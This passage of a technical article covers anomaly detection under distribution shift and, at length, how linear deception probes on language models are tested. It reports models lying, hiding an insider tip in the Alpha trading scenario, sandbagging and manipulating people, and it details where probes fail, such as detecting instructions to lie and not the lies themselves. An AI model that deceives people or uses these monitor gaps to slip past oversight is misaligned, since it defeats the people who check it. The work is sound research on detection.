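|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.783 | 0.864 |
| Full method | 0.841 | 0.963 |
| Without the comparison with normal neighbours | 0.643 | 0.419 |
| Without keeping previously learned normal patterns | 0.659 | 0.280 |

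Removing either safeguard made adaptation much worse than no adaptation. Huang and colleagues attribute this to unlabelled anomalies and to the loss of earlier knowledge. The experiment does not separate the two causes, because neither reduced version trained on every new event.

Selection also produced some wrong pseudo-labels. In a dataset of fetal heart recordings, between 2% and 26% of the events selected as normal in the first four rounds were anomalies. In a dataset of handwritten digits, only 7% of the samples selected as anomalies in the first round were real anomalies, and none were real in the next three rounds. The final AUC was still higher than without adaptation in both datasets, so adaptation can help even when some pseudo-labels are wrong.

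The test conditions differ from those most live detectors face. The researchers created each shift by grouping similar normal events and training only on the largest group. The method also adapted to the whole test set before producing its final scores, whereas most operators need a score as each event arrives. When the researchers added a further filter for wrong pseudo-labels, average AUC varied irregularly with the filter's strength, from 0.771 to 0.829. That range is as large as the improvement from adaptation, 0.058.

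Another safeguard is to estimate how much incidents distort the stream's statistics. If 5% of events are incidents averaging 6 and the rest average 0, the overall average is 0.3, so re-centring on it would make normal events look slightly too low. In *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Normality Distribution Shift in Dynamic Graphs*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) study networks whose connections change over time, such as those between users. They add random connections to clean training data, at rates of 1% to 10%, and train a small model to predict the resulting distortion. During use, they subtract the predicted distortion and rescale events using the corrected average and spread.

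Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real anomalies may distort the statistics differently from random connections, so they also model how normal events usually change over time. Their tests also used artificial anomalies, so the results are only limited evidence about real ones.

### When only alerts receive labels

Contamination can happen even when people supply all the labels. Analysts usually investigate only the events that raise alerts, and many teams then record all other events as normal.

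Suppose there are 200 incidents, 100 of kind A and 100 of kind B. The detector catches 90 of kind A and 20 of kind B, so its real recall is 55%. If analysts investigate only alerts, they find only the 110 incidents the detector flagged. Measured recall is then 100%, as it would be for any detector. The other 90 incidents go into the next training set as normal events.

The next detector trains on 20 events of kind B labelled as incidents and 80 labelled as normal. If its features do not distinguish the 20 from the 80, it learns that such events are normal four times out of five. With a threshold that flags only events more likely to be incidents than not, it misses every event of kind B, and kind B disappears from the records. If recall on kind A stays the same, real recall falls to 45% while measured recall stays at 100%.

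Acting on alerts can also change the labels. If an engineer replaces a disk because of a warning, the disk never fails, and the record may count a correct warning as a false alarm. A detector later trained on that record would learn to ignore the same signs. The record should include what the engineer did and what inspection of the removed disk showed.

A team can weaken this loop by labelling events "unexamined" instead of "normal" when nobody has examined them, and by recording why someone examined each of the others. Some labels also have to come from random audits.

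### Making a small audit go further

Random audits are expensive, but unlabelled events can make their estimates more precise. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model label a large number of events and use a small set of true labels to correct its bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is

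error on model-labelled events + (error by true labels − error by model labels, both on the audited events).

Suppose a language model labels 10,000 events, and by its labels the detector is wrong on 3.0% of them. On 200 audited events, the detector is wrong on 5.0% by the experts' labels and 3.5% by the language model's. The estimated error is 3.0 + (5.0 − 3.5) = 4.5%. This correction removes, on average, the bias from the language model's labels, however poor they are, but the estimate is more precise when those labels are better.

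The method then calculates a lower bound on the average error since deployment, and raises an alarm when this exceeds an upper bound on the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, so the team can check every week without correcting for repeated checks. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with methods that use no labels, whose guarantees require assumptions about the deployed model that are hard to verify.

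The method has two weaknesses for incident detection. First, the audited events must be a random sample, so labels from alerts alone are not enough. Second, the average error since deployment reacts slowly to late failures. If the error is 2% for 90 weeks and then jumps to 12%, the average takes another 23 weeks to pass 4%, even if the team knows every label. A team could restart the average at regular intervals, but it would have to divide the permitted probability of a false alarm among the restarts.

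### An operating routine

Drift detection is only useful if someone knows what to do after an alarm. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* criticises recent methods for not connecting their results to an operational response. The following routine does not depend on any particular detection method.

1. Audit a random sample of events without alerts every month. Record each event's chance of selection, so that the team can use the labels for both evaluation and training.
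2. Inject known incidents on a schedule. With 20 a month and a usual recall of 90%, catching 14 or fewer would happen by chance in about 1% of months. If recall had really fallen to 60%, it would happen in 87% of months. Mark injected incidents and keep them out of the training data, or the next detector may learn to recognise the injection tool.
3. Review every missed incident by kind, whoever found it. Decide whether the kind is novel, has changed form or was always hard to detect. Then search older records for similar events that someone labelled as normal, and correct them before retraining.
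4. Test each retrained model on old kinds before releasing it. Keep some incidents of every kind out of training for this purpose, and compare the new and old models at the same false positive rate. A gain on recent incidents can hide a loss on a kind that has not occurred for a year.
5. Keep an independent alarm, such as a count of failed payments or a telephone line for users. It should not share the detector's features or labels, and the team should not switch it off because the detector has been doing well.

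If the model adapts automatically, the team should also run a frozen copy of the original and examine some of the events that only the frozen copy flags. In the memory leak example, those events would include most of the server's readings by week 10.

The signals are more informative together than separately:

| What the operator sees | Possible causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| More alerts, injected incidents still caught | Normality shift, or more incidents | Label a random sample of the new alerts before changing the threshold |
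| Fewer alerts, injected incidents missed | All scores have fallen, or some data no longer arrive | Check the data feed, then compare normal scores with older ones |
| Fewer alerts, injected incidents still caught | Fewer incidents, or a failed proxy that the injected incidents still carry | Audit events without alerts, and compare with the independent alarm |
| Steady alerts, but the independent alarm finds missed incidents | A novel kind, or a known kind in a new form | Review the misses, and consider giving more of the alert budget to a model of normal events |

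## A worked case: detectors of deception in language models

A deception probe uses a language model's internal activations to score how likely a reply is to be deceptive. Developers want these probes to catch deception that leaves no trace in the text. Training one takes little data, and Tyagi and Heimersheim did it with a handful of dishonest answers. Testing one is much harder, because clear cases of deception are rare and logs don't record what a model believed or intended. Developers therefore rely on substitutes, such as replies a model wrote after being told to lie.

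### Training on contrasting instructions

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer represents each token as a vector h of several thousand numbers. A linear probe turns this vector into a score,

w · h + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. Several later studies reuse a recipe from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe it roughly as follows:

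1. Take a list of statements and place each one after two different instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest.
2. Cut off the end of each statement, run the model on both versions and record the activations of one layer.
3. Fit a logistic regression that separates the two sets of activations.
4. Score a new reply by averaging the scores of its tokens. Set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of replies to ordinary instructions.

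Both versions contain the same statement and differ only in the instruction, so the probe can't separate them by the statement's topic or wording. But *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the statements are scientific facts, so they are true even in the version labelled dishonest. A probe that recognises an instruction to be dishonest will therefore do perfectly on this data even if it can't recognise a lie.

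### Three labels that can disagree

A false statement, an instruction to lie and an intention to deceive often occur together in test data, but they are different labels. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

| Reply | False statement | Instruction to lie | Intention to deceive |
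|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives an outdated fact | Yes | No | No |
| A model gives the right answer although its instructions say to lie | No | Yes | Unclear |
| A model writes a story in which its character lies | Yes | Sometimes | Unclear |
| A model acting as a trader hides a forbidden tip from its manager | Yes | No | Unclear |

The last row is a widely used test in which the model plays a trading program called Alpha and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. Nobody tells the model to lie, but Smith and colleagues point out that it may treat the scenario as fiction and answer as its character would, in which case it isn't trying to mislead anyone real.

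A false answer may also be a conditioned response, as in a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. A researcher can distinguish this from planned deception by changing what the listener knows and checking whether the model's answer changes.

Many researchers avoid the question of intention and instead label lies, meaning statements that the model itself takes to be false. Liars' Bench, a public collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models, does this. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie in Liars' Bench when the model gets a statement wrong under instructions to deceive but gets the same statement right at other times.

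Comparing answers in this way assumes that the prompt has not changed the model's belief. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. They think the prompt changed Gemini's belief about which model it was, which would make the claim sincere. They also describe a test in which a user asks for a single-letter answer and says that a correct one would help to build a weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, but it was hardly deceiving anyone, because it went on to admit this and explain that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan.

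### The 2025 result and its threshold

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%. According to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), they also stressed that such probes were not yet robust.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the work and could reproduce the reported recall only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold so that 1% of tokens scored above it, whereas the method called for 1% of whole replies. With the threshold corrected, recall was 73.2%.

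The difference matters when replies vary in length. Suppose 95 long replies have 1,000 low-scoring tokens each, and 5 short ones have 10 high-scoring tokens each. The high-scoring tokens make up only 0.05% of all tokens, so a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed is lower than their scores. The probe would then flag at least 5% of the replies instead of 1%.

### New styles of reply

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. In the main dataset, each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to give a false answer. The probes used the activations at the last token of each reply. On test questions, their AUC was at least 0.998 for every model size.

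Kumar then added a style to both instructions, such as answering like a pirate or a five-year-old. Each of the eight styles had 200 honest and 200 deceptive replies. The same probes now had a mean AUC of 0.65 for the 1B model, 0.76 for the 4B, 0.61 for the 12B and 0.49 for the 27B. The larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which Kumar thinks is why their probes' performance fell more.

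In a second experiment, Kumar added pirate, formal, robotic and poetic replies to the training data for two of the models. The table shows the mean AUC on the other four styles, which were Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic.

| Model | Neutral training, first experiment | Neutral training, second experiment | Training with four added styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
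| 27B | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

The added styles clearly helped, even on styles absent from training. The middle column casts doubt on Kumar's conclusion that the 27B probe collapsed entirely because of narrow training data. The probe in that column was also trained only on neutral replies, yet it scored 0.92. Kumar attributes the difference to the choice of layer, which was 27 in the first experiment and 34 in the second. If so, changing the layer raised the score far more than adding styles did. A builder could not have identified the better layer from neutral replies, because nearly every layer scored almost perfectly on them.

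### What the probe had learned to recognise

In 29% to 41% of the replies labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. Kumar could therefore test whether the probe depended on the answer being false. For the 27B model, the AUC was 1.000 on questions the model answered falsely and 0.998 on those it answered correctly. For the 4B model, it was 0.998 and 0.999. The probe evidently detected that the model had a deceptive prompt, not that its answer was false. Kumar suggests that such a probe could still monitor intent, but the data do not show whether it detects an intention to deceive or only the instruction to do so.

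The check for a successful lie was also crude, because it only matched replies against the exact text of the correct answer. One reply correctly set the musical *South Pacific* in World War II but counted as a lie because the answer key used "WWII".

A baseline classifier given only the words of each reply did slightly worse than chance for the 27B model. This doesn't show that the probe had found something deeper than wording, because activations also carry information about the prompt, which the baseline lacked. A baseline given the prompt would have been right every time.

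The probe did no better on other kinds of deception. For the 27B model, its AUC was 0.46 on role-play and 0.15 on replies that contradicted the model's own estimated belief, where it usually ranked the honest replies as more deceptive. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar reversal on Llama-3.3-70B, where one probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of lie it was trained on and about 0.28 on others. Training on every kind at once gave high scores on all of them, but left no unseen kind to test.

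### From role-play to insider trading and sandbagging

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B using role-play scenarios, then tested it on three other datasets. Two came from the insider-trading scenario, and the third contained sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). GPT-4o had labelled each reply honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and the researchers left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made the test easier.

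An ordinary probe trained on the role-play data had AUCs of 0.71 and 0.87 on the two insider-trading datasets and 0.61 on sandbagging. Probes trained on labels from the test datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95 using only directions found in the role-play data. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but the role-play probe put its weight on the wrong directions.

To find better ones without using test data, the researchers proceeded in three steps:

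1. They computed the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones.
2. For each component, they gave a language model the eight training examples that scored highest and the eight that scored lowest. It described the contrast in words and rated, from 1 to 10, how well it would carry over to other settings.
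3. They kept the components that received the top rating in two separate runs, and trained a new probe on those alone.

No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 both times. For comparison, the researchers also selected components one at a time by how much each improved the AUC on labelled test data. An operator who faces a new kind of deception has no such labels, so the last column below is an upper limit on what this kind of selection can achieve.

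| Test | All directions | 19 components chosen from descriptions | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report to the manager | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On the insider-trading reports, the selection raised AUC from 0.706 to 0.881, out of a possible 0.929, which is 78% of the possible gain. On sandbagging it recovered 25%, and the resulting AUC of 0.66 is still poor. The other insider-trading dataset left too little room for improvement to be informative. Yoo and Skapars acknowledge that they used one model and one training dataset. The insider-trading task also has the model play a character, so it may simply be closer to the training data than sandbagging is.

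### Keeping the prompt or the wording the same

A stricter test puts true and false answers after the same prompt. von Klinski and colleagues asked models questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, first as an ordinary assistant and then in one of 15 roles, such as a conspiracy theorist. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently said. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe built with the 2025 recipe had an AUC of 0.86 when the prompts differed. The AUC fell to 0.44 when both the true and the false answer followed the same role prompt.

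The researchers suspected that the probe responded to disobedience. In another test, the model was instructed to answer in square brackets, and its reply to "What is 7+6?" was either a correct 13 in round brackets or an incorrect 11 in square ones. The AUC was 0.17, so the probe usually rated the obedient false answer as more honest than the disobedient true one.

The researchers then trained a probe on data that included instructions to give the wrong answer, with both false replies that obeyed and true replies that disobeyed. It reached 0.98 on the role-play test with a shared prompt and 1.00 on the brackets test. The second result is unsurprising because they had designed the training data to remove this proxy. They expect that other proxies remain.

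The wording of a reply can also be a proxy for deception. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied the part of Liars' Bench in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. For Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies were such denials. Classifying replies only by whether they denied knowledge gave an AUC of 0.92.

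They therefore made a slice in which every reply was exactly "I do not know the answer." It contained 78 lies and 112 honest replies. As a baseline, they scored the slice with 1,000 random directions, and the best 2.5% had AUCs above 0.733. Three directions built from role-play by deceptive and honest characters had AUCs between 0.71 and 0.72, within the range that random directions reached.

Another direction did better, with an AUC of 0.793 (95% interval 0.728 to 0.852). The researchers built it by comparing questions that the model could answer with questions that nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. The same method worked on Mistral, barely worked on Qwen and did not work on Gemma, where the slice had only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials answered different questions, so the direction may partly reflect differences between the questions.

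### Models trained to lie

A model trained to lie can do so without being instructed to. Cooney and colleagues made 13 versions of two Qwen models with hidden behaviours. One treated every user as female but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

They measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest replies that a detector leaves unflagged. For probes made by the 2025 recipe, the median fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models, while the AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.75. The probes still had some ability to rank lies above honest replies, but the threshold set on ordinary replies barely separated the two. The probes also did poorly when prompts produced the same gender behaviour, so the kind of lie seems to matter at least as much as the training.

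A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected replies whose reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a test case is a lie already requires a way to detect it, so lies that nobody can detect never enter the test.

### Detecting unusual internal processing

The Alignment Research Center proposed another approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, which needs no examples of deception. It is meant to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons. The builder collects trusted examples, in which people are confident that nothing is wrong, and describes how the model processes them. The detector then flags new cases that do not fit this description.

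The usual illustration is a model that predicts what a camera in a vault will show. Normally it predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will be there. If a thief puts a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the model makes the same prediction, but it may do so because of the screen. A detector that compares only inputs and outputs could miss this difference.

The simplest version of the method fits a Gaussian distribution to the activations on trusted examples and flags inputs whose activations are improbable under it. Like other models of normal events, it also flags rare but harmless cases. More ambitious versions try to identify which parts of the network explain its output on trusted examples, and flag cases where other parts have an important effect on the output.

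If people can check any case given enough time, they can make the trusted set very broad and treat everything outside it as suspicious. The problem is harder when people can check only easy cases and the detector has to judge difficult ones, because a model may well process a difficult case in new ways even when it is honest.

Suppose easy honest cases have anomaly scores that follow N(0, 1), difficult honest cases N(2, 1) and difficult deceptive cases N(3, 1). A threshold that flags 1% of the easy honest cases catches 75% of the deceptive ones, but it also flags 37% of the difficult honest ones. A threshold high enough to flag only 1% of the difficult honest cases catches 9% of the deceptive ones.

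A builder can measure this on tasks with known answers by keeping all the difficult ones out of the trusted set, but the test cannot include cases too difficult for anyone to check. Also, if a model behaved well in the trusted examples only because people were watching, the detector would learn to treat that reason as normal.

### Agent incidents as test cases

Real incidents could provide examples of deception that nobody asked for, which the artificial tests lack. Von Klinski and colleagues cite an incident report that the AI Security Institute published in August 2026 as a case of language models manipulating real people to advance their objectives.

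To use an incident as a test, the evaluator should fix the probe, layer and threshold before looking at the transcripts. Reviewers who have not seen the scores should then give each message separate labels for false statements, instructions to lie and evidence of intent to deceive. The evaluator also needs ordinary messages from the same agent on similar tasks, to check whether the probe is only detecting the task.

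Even a long transcript counts as one incident. With three incidents of 100 deceptive messages each and a correlation of 0.5 within each incident, the effective sample size is about 6. It is smaller still if the incidents involve the same model or the same kind of task.

With so few incidents, misses can be more informative than catches. If a developer's claim that its probe catches 95% of such incidents is true, the chance that the probe misses both of two independent incidents is 1 in 400. If the probe caught both, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate would still be 78%.

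If staff found every incident by reading the model's written reasoning, every test case contains reasoning that reveals the deception. Smith and colleagues warn that a detector that works on such cases may recognise only deception that the model puts into words. Cooney and colleagues add that there is no principled way to generalise from the cases people have caught to other failures, particularly in more capable models.

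An evaluator can run an old transcript through a new model and apply the new model's probe, but that model did not write the transcript, and its activations may differ from those it would have when deceiving someone itself. Before relying on a monitor, a buyer should ask whether the developer has tested it on earlier incidents, which model wrote the transcripts, and when the developer set the threshold.

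### What an evaluator could claim today

| Claim about a deception probe | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| It recognises instructions to lie like those in its training data | Yes, often almost perfectly |
| It ranks new kinds of lie above honest replies | For some models and kinds, so each needs its own test |
| It catches most new kinds of lie at a false positive rate of 1% | No |
| It shows what a model believes or intends | No |

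The third row rests mainly on Al Zami and colleagues. They set thresholds to flag 1% of the honest replies in each dataset, which is easier than setting one in advance. The best result among the six detectors they compared this way, across four models, was catching 47% of the lies. If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, that detector would raise about 21 false alerts for every true one. A threshold set on ordinary replies can do much worse. With one such threshold, a probe flagged none of the 139 false denials of knowledge, although its AUC on them was 0.94.

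The seven datasets in Liars' Bench are also a small sample of the ways a model can lie. Even if a probe had missed none of the seven kinds of lie, the 95% upper limit on the share of kinds it would miss would be 35%, and that limit would hold only if future kinds resembled these.

A careful evaluator could report what share of certain kinds of lie a probe caught on one version of one model, at a threshold fixed beforehand. The evaluator should also give separate false positive rates for ordinary replies, honest role-play and honest denials of knowledge, and specify whether the label recorded an instruction, a false answer or a verified belief. Based on these results, a team could use the probe to choose which transcripts people read first, but could not treat a low score as evidence that the model was honest.
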